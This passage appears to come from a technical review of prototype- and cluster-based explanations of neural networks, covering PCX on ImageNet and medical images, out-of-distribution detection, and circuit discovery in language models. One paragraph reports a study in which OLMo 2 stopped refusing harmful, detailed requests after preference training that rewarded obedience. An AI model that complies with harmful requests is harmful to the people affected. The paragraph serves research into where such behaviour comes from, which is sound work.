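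Dreyer and colleagues examined several ImageNet pictures that the networks classified correctly but that had low likelihoods. One showed an ostrich behind a fence, and the network relied heavily on fence concepts that the image's nearest prototype lacks. Another showed a stuffed or model eagle hanging indoors, without the usual evidence from the surroundings and the yellow beak. Because a low likelihood does not necessarily indicate a mistake, someone has to look at the concepts to decide whether the deviation matters.

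### What the ImageNet prototypes revealed

Many of the prototypes that Dreyer and colleagues found in ImageNet correspond to recognisable subgroups of a class. The hen prototypes separate brown, white and black birds, and the ice bear prototypes separate animals on ice from animals in water. A single prototype for "fireboat" shows boats spraying a little water, while two or four prototypes separate spraying boats from those that aren't spraying. One prototype for "buckeye", a kind of chestnut, shows the whole tree with no visible fruit. The researchers suggest that such pictures might not belong in the training set, or that new predictions close to this prototype could carry a warning.

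Other prototypes exposed wrong labels. The creators of ImageNet collected pictures by searching image databases for each category's name, and ambiguous names brought in unrelated objects:

| ImageNet class | What one or more prototypes show |
|---|---|
| Tiger cat | Tigers |
| Lacewing (an insect) | Leopard lacewing butterflies |
| Passenger car (of a train) | Buses and road cars |
| Lynx | Blue lynx ragdolls, a type of house cat |

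These errors affect later comparisons too. One of the low-likelihood pictures was a real tiger cat asleep on a jaguar-patterned blanket, and its nearest prototype was a tiger. A user who had not checked the prototypes could have taken the tiger as the standard for a normal tiger cat.

The prototypes also revealed more accompanying objects like the tennis balls with dogs and the fences in front of lynxes. One prototype for white wolves has high relevance on fence concepts, and cats contribute to the "bucket" class. One prototype for "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, consists of soldiers whose heads are outside the picture, and the network relied on their uniforms. Dreyer and colleagues attribute this to random cropping, a common way of adding variety to training data, which had removed the helmets but kept the label.

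In the "carton" class, whether a cue is typical or unusual can depend on how many prototypes the researchers allow. With one prototype, the most relevant concept at the centre was a grey watermark of Chinese characters laid over the whole picture. A search for outliers would not flag the watermark, because the network normally uses it to recognise cartons. Anders and colleagues had already found Chinese characters in this class with SpRAy. Dreyer and colleagues add that one channel relevant to cartons responds to thin lines such as spider webs, and that both the watermark and the writing on boxes probably activate it. "Watermark" therefore describes what the channel detects in these pictures, and may not describe what it detects in others.

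With the same single prototype, pictures of cats sitting in cartons formed a group far from the centre, and cat features were the most relevant concepts for their "carton" score. The network was highly confident that these pictures showed cartons, so checking its confidence would not have flagged them. When the researchers used eight prototypes, one of them represented the cat pictures.

All of these findings rest on relevance scores and on people's descriptions of the pictures. Dreyer and colleagues do not report removing the cats or the watermark and measuring the change in the "carton" score. The wrong labels can be confirmed without such a test, because anyone can see that a tiger is not a tiger cat.

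### Cues that researchers planted

ImageNet has no complete list of confounders to check the prototypes against. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) applied PCX to medical data containing some cues they had planted and others they knew of. They planted each cue in a fixed share of one class's examples. For example, ECG recordings come from several electrodes called leads, and they inserted a constant signal into the first second of one lead in half of the recordings labelled with an enlarged left heart chamber.

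| Data and network | Cue | Prototypes found with PCX |
|---|---|---|
| ECG, one-dimensional ResNet | Constant signal, planted in 50% of the class | One clearly uses it |
| Skin photographs, ResNet-50 | Black microscope circle, planted in 20% | One clearly uses it |
| Endoscopy, ResNet-50 | Timestamp, planted in 10% | One clearly uses it |
| Endoscopy, VGG-16 | Insertion tube, already in the data | One shows the tube in all its pictures, but no concept for it |
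| Chest X-rays, VGG-16 | Extra brightness, planted in 10% | One appears to use it, through concepts that are hard to interpret |
| Chest X-rays, VGG-16 | Pacemaker, already in the data | No separate prototype; the cue appears in several |
| Chest X-rays, vision transformer | Extra brightness, planted in 10% | One uses it |
| Endoscopy, vision transformer | Timestamp, planted in 10% | None mainly uses it |

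The ECG prototype covered 50% of the test data, matching the share of recordings with the planted signal. SpRAy also grouped the affected recordings together, but they did not look like outliers because they made up half of the class. A search for unusual predictions could miss this signal, as it could the carton watermark, but a list of normal strategies can reveal both.

The most worrying result is in the last row, for the vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. When Pahde and colleagues added the timestamp to every test picture, this network's accuracy fell from 93% to 42%, while VGG-16's fell from 97% to 68% and ResNet-50's from 97% to 60%. Yet the transformer's prototypes reflected clinically valid features. Pahde and colleagues explain that units in the transformer's last layer can have positive or negative activations, so the size of an activation doesn't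 indicate how strongly a concept is present. The absence of a suspicious prototype is therefore weak evidence that a network has no suspicious strategy.

The pacemaker cue appeared in several prototypes for a different reason. One channel that appears to detect pacemakers was relevant in most of them, so the cue did not distinguish one group of X-rays from another. Looking only at the differences between prototypes would have hidden the cue, but it was visible in the list of each prototype's most relevant concepts.

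### Detecting unrelated pictures

A classifier has to choose one of its categories even when a picture shows none of them. A network trained on birds will label a photograph of a bedroom as some species, sometimes with high confidence. PCX can help detect such inputs, a task called out-of-distribution detection, because a bedroom is unlikely to produce the usual combination of concepts for any bird.

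Dreyer and colleagues tested this with three kinds of network (VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet) on three datasets: CUB-200, which has 200 bird species, CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, and the first 50 classes of ImageNet. They mixed the normal test pictures with pictures from unrelated collections, such as indoor scenes, places and textures. The score is the probability, in per cent, that a detector rates a random normal picture as more normal than a random unrelated one, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The table shows the average score over the three networks and four unrelated collections per dataset.

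| Detector | CUB-200 | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence (the network's highest class probability) | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Energy (a combination of all the class scores) | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance between activations and class centres | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |
| PCX with Euclidean distance | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| PCX with likelihood | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |

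PCX was the best detector for the bird networks, and Energy was slightly better on the other two datasets. Energy's low average on CUB-200 comes mostly from the EfficientNet model, where it scored 47.7 on one collection and 63.9 on another. For the other two networks, PCX averages 98.5 and Energy 95.7, so PCX still leads, but by less than in the table.

These figures are little evidence about mixtures, because Dreyer and colleagues used a single Gaussian per class for detection. Comparing the last two rows does test the effect of the covariance, which helped most on CIFAR-10. Several prototypes per class might raise the scores further, but the researchers left that to future work.

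The Mahalanobis detector is a weaker baseline than it may appear. On the same unrelated images, its ImageNet results ranged from 19.6 for VGG-16 to 99.0 for ResNet-18. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) attributes this kind of inconsistency to large differences in the length of the activation vectors, which violate the assumption that the vectors follow Gaussian distributions. Dividing each vector by its length improved the method consistently across 44 models. PCX also normalises its vectors, so some of its advantage over the Mahalanobis detector may come from this step rather than from using relevance.

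Chhetri, Korhonen and colleagues (2025) test a similar idea on harder data in *NERO*. They measure how far a picture's relevance vector is from the average vector of the nearest class. Their score also includes the relevance that goes to the bias and the activations of the least relevant neurons. They trained networks on healthy endoscopy pictures and treated pictures of disease as unfamiliar. These two groups are much more alike than birds and bedrooms.

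| Network and dataset | NERO | Best of ten other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Kvasir-v2 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| DeiT (a vision transformer), Kvasir-v2 | 92.7 | 94.5 |
| ResNet-18, GastroVision | 76.0 | 79.8 |
| DeiT, GastroVision | 82.0 | 77.0 |

The scores are on the same scale as before, and NERO beat all the others in one of the four cases. It did better on a second measure, the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. On Kvasir-v2, NERO's rate was 28.8% for ResNet-18 and 19.0% for DeiT, the lowest of any detector. But on GastroVision the rate was above 70% for every detector, which is too high for practical use. Relevance is competitive with older signals for detecting unfamiliar pictures, but on this evidence it isn't generally better.

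An advantage of PCX is that users can examine its failures. A VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet labelled a blurry picture from an indoor-scene collection "Windsor tie", and PCX treated the prediction as normal. Comparing the picture with the tie prototype showed why, as a concept for blur supplied more than 10% of the relevance in both. Many of the training pictures of ties had a low resolution, so the network had learned blur as evidence for ties. Another detector might have made the same mistake without revealing the flaw in the training data.

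As the same case shows, a high likelihood means that the network is behaving as it did on its training pictures, including by using any flawed strategies it learned from them. Dreyer and colleagues propose that once people have examined the prototypes, a program can validate new predictions automatically by assigning each one to a prototype. That would work only for prototypes that people had found legitimate. A prediction close to the watermark or blur prototypes should trigger a warning because it is typical of a flawed strategy.

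### Floods and cars

Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, extended PCX from networks that label whole images to networks that locate things within them. They used drone photographs of a flood in Germany's Ahr valley. One network, PIDNet, segments the images by marking which pixels show floodwater. The other, YOLOv6s6, draws boxes around cars.

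| | PIDNet (flood segmentation) | YOLOv6s6 (car detection) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8.06 million | 41.32 million |
| Training images | 1,321 | 435, after training on another drone dataset |
| Validation images | 244 | 179 |
| Performance | 91% of pixels correct; overlap score 0.833 | F1 score for cars 0.571 |
| Prototypes | 10 | 4 |

An F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cars found, and 0.571 is low. The procedure is otherwise the same as for classification, with one relevance vector for each flood mask or box.

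PIDNet needed a new LRP rule because it combines its branches by multiplying one signal by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. Heydari and colleagues assign all the relevance to the signal, reasoning that the gate only adjusts its strength. They took the flood prototypes from a layer above these multiplications, so the rule affects the heatmaps on the photographs but not the grouping. Three of the ten flood prototypes show long, narrow stretches of water, one shows a wide flooded plain, and one shows small floods in streets.

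The four car prototypes are white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. The researchers conclude that the network has developed four ways of detecting cars, but the division by colour may be due in large part to their use of the network's first stage. A later layer might have separated cars by shape or viewing angle.

The blurry prototype covers 11% of the training examples, and its cosine similarity to the average car is −0.98. The concepts that usually support a detection count against it here, and vice versa. Heydari and colleagues interpret this as a sign of poor data and suggest warning users when a new prediction falls into this group. The reversal could also come from a sign change in the relevance scores at that early layer, a possibility they don't rule out. In that case, the warning might still be useful, but the prototype would be weaker evidence of how the network recognises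 blurry cars.

In the paper's example of an outlier, the network detected a window on a roof as a white car. The top concept, which responds to the side windows of white vehicles, had much more relevance than in the nearest prototype, and PCX flagged the detection. An emergency team would want to catch this kind of error. But the paper shows only this case and gives no figures for how many false detections PCX flags or how many real cars it flags by mistake.

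## Grouping the internal computations of language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Researchers often explain a prediction by scoring the model's internal parts instead of the words in the prompt. These parts include attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are layers of simple units like those of an image classifier. Each explanation is a list of numbers. Researchers could group these lists as they group heatmaps, but they usually average them over a dataset. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, argue that averaging can merge several strategies into one, and propose grouping the explanations first.

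### Scoring a connection

One common test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", and researchers measure its success by the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John". To score a connection between two parts of the model, they alter the prompt to remove the repeated name, for instance by replacing the second "John" with an unrelated name. They then run the model on the original sentence but give that connection the value it has on the altered one. If the gap shrinks, the connection contributed to the correct answer.

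Scoring every connection this way takes one run of the model for each. GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, has 32,491 connections by Rai and colleagues' count, and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have about a million. Researchers therefore usually estimate the scores from slopes, with a method known as attribution patching:

$$\text{score}(a) \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,\left(a_{\text{altered}} - a_{\text{original}}\right)$$

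Here $m$ is the gap between the two logits and $a$ is the connection's value. If the value is 2 on the original prompt and 0.5 on the altered one, and the slope is 3, the estimate is 3 × (0.5 − 2) = −4.5, meaning that swapping the value would reduce the gap by about 4.5. A single backward pass gives the slopes for all the connections. The formula is Input×Gradient with the altered prompt, instead of zero, as the point of comparison. EAP-IG, a slower but more accurate version, averages the slope over several points between the two prompts.

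### One circuit for a whole dataset

The usual method averages each connection's score over hundreds of prompts for one task and keeps the highest-ranked connections. Together with the parts they join, these form a circuit, a subset of the model that is supposed to carry out the task. To check a circuit, researchers give every connection outside it the value from the altered prompt and calculate its faithfulness:

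$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

In this formula, $m(G)$ is the average gap for the full model, $m(C)$ is the gap when only the circuit works normally, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the gap when no part of the model does. If these are 4, 3 and −1, the faithfulness is (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The score can exceed 1, because a circuit can leave out parts that push the model away from the right answer, and it can fall below 0 if the circuit does worse than the empty circuit. It becomes unstable when the full model does only slightly better than the empty circuit, because the denominator is then close to zero.

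An invented example shows what averaging does when a dataset contains two strategies in equal numbers:

| Connection | Score on addition prompts | Score on memory prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A circuit of the four best connections contains A, B, C and D. Its faithfulness is high because it works on both kinds of prompt, but no prompt uses all four connections. An averaged circuit can therefore pass a faithfulness test and still describe a computation that the model never performs. This failure is harder to notice than that of the average ship heatmap, which was visibly useless.

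### Earlier clustering by gradients and features

Two earlier projects grouped a language model's predictions by what happens inside it. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, which they call quanta, and that larger models learn more of them. To look for these skills, they collected 10,000 tokens that a 19-million-parameter model predicted almost perfectly. For each token they computed the gradient of the model's error, which lists how much a small change in each weight would change that error. Two predictions with similar gradients probably depend on the same weights. They grouped the gradients by spectral clustering, the technique that SpRAy uses for heatmaps, and the predictions in some of the clusters had a recognisable behaviour in common.

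Other findings by Michaud and colleagues suggest that general text is hard to summarise in this way. For most tokens, predictions improve at several model sizes as models grow, which suggests that several skills contribute to one prediction. A method that puts every prediction in exactly one group can't represent that. The theory also holds that skill use follows a power law, with the $k$-th most common skill used at a frequency proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. With their measured $\alpha$ of 0.083, the ten most common skills would account for only about a fifth of predictions. They call their evidence for the power law tentative, but if it holds, a short list of prototypes can only cover a much narrower dataset.

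In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a long list of learned features. They scored each feature by its effect on the output, using slopes as above, and kept whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce in the circuit as an error term. They used Michaud and colleagues' approach to automatically find thousands of behaviours in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, and produced one feature circuit for each.

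They studied subject-verb agreement most closely, and found that fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance. The circuit for sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like" overlapped heavily with the one for openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", where a different kind of phrase separates the subject from the verb. It overlapped less with the circuit for simple openings such as "The parents". The model apparently uses partly different components to apply the same grammar rule, depending on the sentence.

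### Two tasks in one circuit

Rai and colleagues tested directly whether a single circuit can hide two strategies. They used four tasks: the Mary and John sentences, additions such as "10 + 50 =", continuing a repeated sequence of names, and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists the object in each lettered box and ends with a phrase such as "Box D contains the". They ran the tasks on GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all small by the standards of late 2026, and left out any task that a model could not do reasonably well.

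For each pair of tasks, they found one circuit from 600 examples of the first task, one from 600 examples of the second and one from an equal mixture of 600. Each circuit contained the top 5% of connections. They then measured its faithfulness on 200 new examples of each task. These are the results for addition and entity binding in Llama:

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
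|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, while the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 15% appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its faithfulness could mistake it for a single strategy.

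With EAP-IG, the pattern held for all ten combinations of model and task pair, and the mixed circuit never scored below 0.46 on either task. The pattern is less reliable with other scoring methods. With plain attribution patching, it appeared in seven of nine combinations, and the pair in the table was one of the two exceptions. There the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding, so averaging had dropped most of one strategy instead of merging the two. Both outcomes mislead a reader who expects one circuit to describe the whole dataset. Measuring faithfulness on each task separately reveals a dropped strategy but not a merged one.

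### Different circuits within one task

A dataset that deliberately mixes two tasks is artificial, so Rai and colleagues also looked for differences within each task. They wrote 32 variants, changing features such as the number of people in the sentence, the position of the box in the list, or whether the prompt used names or letters. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant, then applied each circuit to other variants that differed from the circuit's own variant in one respect.

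A circuit from variant $i$ fails to transfer to variant $j$ if it is less faithful on $j$ than $j$'s own circuit is, by more than the measurement noise. To estimate the noise, the researchers drew two random resamples of a variant's test prompts 2,000 times and recorded the difference in faithfulness between them. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these differences for the noisier variant of the pair. They excluded one pair because a denominator close to zero raised its noise estimate to about 1.2 on the faithfulness scale.

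| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John sentences | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total of 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

So at least one variant's circuit works for both variants in fewer than a third of the pairs. But these counts include small failures as well as large ones. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the third object in a list scored 0.39 on questions about the eighth object, while the circuit for the eighth object scored 0.93. For addition, the noise was so low that a shortfall of about 0.03 could count as a failure. Of the seven pairs that failed in both directions, one had a shortfall of 0.059 in one direction, just over the threshold of 0.053.

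The two circuits in each of the seven pairs still had a lot in common. Their Jaccard similarity (the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them) was 0.30 to 0.48, whereas two random circuits of the same size would score 0.026. Circuits from two halves of the same variant's examples scored only 0.58, so some of the apparent difference between strategies is variation in the method. "Different strategies" here means that the model weights and combines many of the same parts differently.

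### Grouping before averaging

Data-driven Circuit Discovery adds a step to the usual method by dividing the examples into groups before averaging their scores. In the version that Rai and colleagues tested, each example has its own list of scores, one per connection. For each example, the program finds the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score, then replaces each score with 1 if its connection is in the set and 0 if it is not.

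This step discards the relative sizes of the scores it keeps. An example with scores of 60, 30, 9.5 and 0.5 on four connections becomes the list 1, 1, 1, 0. An example with scores of 9.5, 30, 60 and 0.5 becomes the same list, although it relies mostly on a different connection. The step also discards the sign of each score, as GAM does. Rai and colleagues report similar results without this step, which suggests that such cases were uncommon in their data.

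Each list still has one entry per connection, so the program shortens it to 20 numbers using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the examples differ most and records each example's position along them. K-means then sorts the examples into $K$ groups.

The gap statistic chooses $K$. It compares how tightly the real examples cluster with how tightly structureless data would. Let $W_K$ be the total squared distance of the examples from the centres of their groups. This total falls as $K$ grows even if there are no real groups, so the program also creates 20 artificial datasets, with points scattered evenly over the range of the real ones, and clusters each of them in the same way. The statistic is

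$$\text{Gap}(K) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{b=1}^{20} \ln W_K^{(b)} - \ln W_K$$

where $W_K^{(b)}$ is the total for artificial dataset $b$. The program picks the smallest $K$ whose gap is at least as large as the next one, minus a margin for the variation among the artificial datasets. Suppose the margin is 0.05 and the totals are as follows, with one typical figure standing in for the artificial data:

| $K$ | Real examples | Artificial data | Gap |
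|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 20 | 48 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 17 | 40 | 0.86 |

Two groups fail the rule because 0.18 is far below 0.83, while three pass because 0.88 is above 0.81. Unlike the eigengap, the rule could not return a single group in this study, because the search covered only 2 to 20 groups.

Finally, the program finds a circuit for each group by the usual averaging. A group's circuit is therefore a kind of mean prototype, and Rai and colleagues also tried the circuit of the group's medoid as a baseline. Both circuits are too large to read directly, since 5% of a million connections is 50,000. As with SpRAy, people have to work out what a group represents mainly by looking at its examples.

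### Clusters against random groups

Rai and colleagues ran the method on mixtures of tasks and variants without labelling the examples. On mixtures of different tasks, it produced seven groups for GPT-2, seven for Qwen and eleven for Llama, and every group contained examples of only one task. In GPT-2, the circuits from groups of name sequences scored highly on new sequences and close to zero on almost all Mary and John sentences, and the other circuits did the reverse.

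For comparison, the researchers split the same examples at random into groups of the same sizes and found a circuit for each group. These groups mixed the tasks, and their circuits worked on both. The control is needed because any set of circuits will vary somewhat, and taking the best of several circuits for each example raises the score even if the groups are meaningless. However, the control doesn't rule out that the original groups reflect only the wording of the prompts. Prompts for different tasks share little wording, so a program that sorted them by text alone would probably separate them too. Lapuschkin and colleagues checked for this with images by clustering the horse pictures themselves.

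The results within single tasks were weaker. The gap statistic produced a median of 10 groups where there were only two or three variants, so the researchers set $K$ to the known number of variants. The results therefore show how the method performs when the number of groups is already known.

On the seven pairs whose circuits failed to transfer either way, the groups matched the variants well. All the Mary and John examples and 87–99% of the entity-binding examples fell into groups that one variant dominated, compared with 50% for random assignment. The researchers then tested whether the groups' circuits worked on different variants. The circuits clearly did in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups, but this difference could easily be luck. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. In one comparison, between prompts that separated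 their items with commas and prompts that used full stops, each group contained equal numbers of both.

The method thus worked best where the variants differed most, and a direct transfer test had already found those cases. Its usefulness on a dataset with no known variants depends on choosing $K$ well, which the gap statistic did not do within tasks. Rai and colleagues also do not specify how to assign a new example to a group, whereas PCX does this by comparing likelihoods.

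### Many answers to one question

A model can also use several strategies for a single prompt, because it samples its text and can give a different answer each time. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) group these answers jointly by meaning and attribution. For each of 300 ambiguous questions from the AmbigQA dataset, they collected 500 different answers of up to 20 tokens from Qwen3-8B.

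Each answer gets two vectors. One comes from a separate model that gives similar vectors to answers with similar meanings. The other contains an attribution score for each feature of a transcoder, a model trained to imitate an MLP layer using many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature's score is its activation in the question multiplied by the slope of an answer token's logit with respect to that activation, averaged over all the tokens in the answer. Each answer also has a weight $P_n$, based on how probable its tokens are on average under the language model.

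The researchers borrow their objective from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that studies how much accuracy a shorter description costs. The algorithm looks for the groups that minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k + \beta\left[\gamma D_e + (1-\gamma) D_a\right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is group $k$'s share of the total weight. The first term, the rate, is 0 for a single group and grows as the answers spread over more groups. The distortions $D_e$ and $D_a$ are the average distances of answers from their group's centre in meaning and in attribution, respectively. $D_e$ uses the squared distance from the mean, and $D_a$ uses the sum of absolute differences from each feature's median. A larger $\beta$ produces more groups, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between meaning and attribution.

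The algorithm starts with one group and repeatedly reassigns answers, recalculates the centres, splits groups and removes unneeded ones. It accepts a split or removal only if this lowers the total. Splitting a single group into two equal halves raises the rate by ln 2, or 0.69. If the split lowers $D_e$ by 0.08 and $D_a$ by 2, and $\gamma$ is 0.5, it reduces the rest of the total by 0.52 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and by 1.04 when $\beta$ is 1. The algorithm would therefore make the split only with the larger $\beta$. The number of groups depends on $\beta$, which a person still has to choose.

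One question asked who sang "If God was one of us". With $\beta$ at 0.5, the algorithm found three groups. One contained formatted answers that named a solo artist, another contained answers that described a band, and the third contained plainly formatted answers. The artists the model made up varied widely within each group. Raising $\beta$ to 0.75 gave five groups, and raising it to 1 gave nine, most of them subdivisions of the earlier ones.

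The groups followed style more than content, even though $\gamma = 0.5$ gives the two distortions equal weight. The distortions differ greatly in size. In Cho and colleagues' results for $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the meaning distortion $D_e$ is 0.18 and the attribution distortion $D_a$ is 9.15, so meaning contributes only about 2% of the combined distortion. At that setting the method is close to grouping by attribution alone.

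The researchers compared their groups with those from k-means run on meaning alone and on attribution alone, choosing the number of groups to give a similar rate. Their method had the lowest combined distortion in 94% of settings. This is weak evidence, because their method is designed to minimise combined distortion and k-means is not.

The comparison also seems uneven. With $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the new method left nearly everything in one group, with a $D_a$ of 18.85. K-means on attribution never got below 24.74, even with many groups. Splitting a group can't raise $D_a$ if each group's centre is its median, so the k-means scores probably used means. The choice matters for features that are usually zero. If a feature is 0 in four answers and 10 in a fifth, the average distance is 2 from the median and 3.2 from the mean. Some of the new method's advantage may therefore come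 from how it calculates the centres rather than from better groups.

### Steering with a representative answer

Cho and colleagues got better evidence by changing the model's activations. For each group, they chose one real answer near the centre as its prototype and took the 5 or 10 features with the largest scores in its attribution. They then strengthened or weakened these features as the model processed the question, at strengths $\epsilon$ from −1 to 1. At −1, a feature that supports the answer drops to zero, and at 1 its activation doubles. If the features drive the group's answers, the logits of those answers should rise with $\epsilon$.

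The table compares the group's prototype with a random answer from the same group and with the prototype of a group that k-means formed from meaning alone. The logit changes are for $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$.

| Source of the features | Rank correlation with $\epsilon$, over nine settings | Logit change at $\epsilon = -1$ | Logit change at $\epsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype of a joint group | 0.20 to 0.35 | −1.80 | +0.63 |
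| Random answer from a joint group | 0.10 to 0.22 | −1.13 | +0.20 |
| Prototype of a meaning-only group | −0.13 to 0.05 | −0.38 | −0.51 |

The prototypes of groups formed from both attribution and meaning had the most consistent effect, though the correlations are modest. Groups formed from meaning alone gave features with no consistent effect, which supports using attributions to form groups. The comparison leaves out prototypes of groups formed from attribution alone, so it does not show whether adding meaning helped.

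The advantage did not carry over to MMLU, a set of exam questions. On 209 of these questions, a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, responded clearly to steering, but the correlations were similar for prototypes (0.31 to 0.52) and random answers from the same groups (0.30 to 0.53). For Qwen3-8B, the correlations were close to zero whatever the source of the features. When the researchers ran the original questions on Gemma3-4B, k-means on attribution alone had a lower combined distortion than their method in four of nine settings. The evidence that a prototype describes its group better than any other member therefore comes from one model on one dataset.

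### Groups of components and groups of training data

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar tools to group the neurons of a circuit instead of the examples. It compares which input tokens drive each neuron and which outputs the neuron raises or lowers, then applies spectral clustering with a number of groups that a person chooses. The groups divide one computation into steps, such as getting from "Dallas" to "Texas" and then to "Austin", whereas grouping examples separates inputs that the model handles differently.

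In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) group prompts by the training examples that may have changed the model's response to them. They studied OLMo 2, an open model, before and after a training stage that taught it to prefer some responses over others. One cluster contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, such as a word limit. The model refused these requests before this stage and obeyed them afterwards. The matching training examples had rewarded obedience. Removing the 30,000 training examples most similar to this change and repeating the stage reduced the harmful responses by 63%. Such groups point to the training data behind a behaviour but don't show which internal parts of the model carry it out.

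## Testing whether prototypes describe the model

Steering a model with a prototype's features, as Cho and colleagues did, tests whether those features affect the output. That is only one of the things a user of prototypes needs to know. The white wolf prototype, which has high relevance on fences, is a convenient example:

| Question | For the fence prototype |
|---|---|
| Does the prototype resemble its members? | Do the other pictures in the group also have high relevance on fences? |
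| Would the same groups return on other data? | Would a fence group appear again in a different set of wolf pictures? |
| Do the members share a strategy? | Does the network arrive at "white wolf" in the same way for all of them? |
| Does the model depend on the features named? | Would the "white wolf" score fall if someone removed the fence? |

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. The horse pictures with the photographer's tag formed two groups, one portrait and one landscape. Both groups might well reappear in new data, although they show the same strategy. A tidy group could also form around a feature that has little effect on the output, if the attribution method gives that feature too much relevance.

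Resemblance is the easiest property to achieve, because clustering algorithms group similar vectors by design, but similar vectors don't guarantee similar behaviour. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a clustering explanation uses the model's behaviour on one representative to summarise its behaviour on the whole cluster. The error is the difference between the model's behaviour on the representative and its behaviour on each member.

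In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) measured something close to this error. They grouped a network's activations at several layers, described each picture by the sequence of groups it passed through, and trained a random forest to predict the network's output from that sequence alone. For a network that sorted portraits into five hair categories, the forest matched the network's output 81% of the time with five groups at the final layer, 88% with ten and about 90% with fifteen, and hardly improved with more. The same check would be of little use for PCX, which fits its prototypes inside one class, where nearly every member has the same predicted label. A useful version would have to predict something finer, such as how the class score responds to an edit.

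### The five PCX measures

Dreyer and colleagues evaluated their prototypes with five measures.

Faithfulness measures how much the class score depends on a prototype's most relevant concepts. For each picture, the program finds the nearest prototype of its class, sets that prototype's most relevant concepts to zero one at a time, and records how far the class score falls. The result is the area under the curve of these drops. For example, if a score of 10 falls to 6, 4 and 3 as three concepts are removed, the average drop is (4 + 6 + 7)/3 = 5.7. If a worse order gives scores of 9, 7 and 3, the average drop is 3.7.

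Stability measures how similar the prototypes fitted to different subsets of the data are. The researchers fitted five prototypes to each of several subsets made by ten-fold division. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair prototypes from different subsets to maximise total similarity, and the score is the cosine similarity within pairs. If each subset leaves out one tenth of the data, as is usual, any two subsets share about 89% of their pictures, so this is a mild test.

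Sparseness measures how few concepts dominate a prototype, which affects how easy it is to read. It starts from the cosine similarity between the absolute values of the prototype $\mu$ and a vector with equal entries:

$$\text{sim}(\mu) = \frac{\sum_c |\mu_c|}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\sum_c \mu_c^2}}$$

With four concepts, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) has a similarity of 1, and (1, 0, 0, 0) has a similarity of 0.5, so lower similarity means a sparser prototype. The published scores are higher for sparser prototypes, so they are presumably one minus this similarity.

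The coverage score is the share of held-out predictions that PCX assigns to the correct known group. It is unrelated to the feature coverage that SP-LIME maximises. The outlier detection score measures how well the likelihood separates predictions in the known groups from those outside them, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

The table gives the results on ImageNet for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, in that order, averaged over the layers of each network.

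| Measure | LRP, basic rule | Input×Gradient | LRP, mixed rules | Activation, maximum | Activation, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 12.2 / 14.2 / 7.4 | 12.2 / 14.2 / 6.7 | 12.6 / 13.6 / 7.5 | 11.9 / 12.5 / 6.3 | 11.1 / 13.1 / 5.9 |
| Stability | 91.7 / 90.6 / 96.1 | 91.8 / 90.7 / 84.1 | 98.1 / 99.0 / 99.0 | 99.3 / 99.2 / 99.1 | 98.7 / 98.8 / 92.8 |
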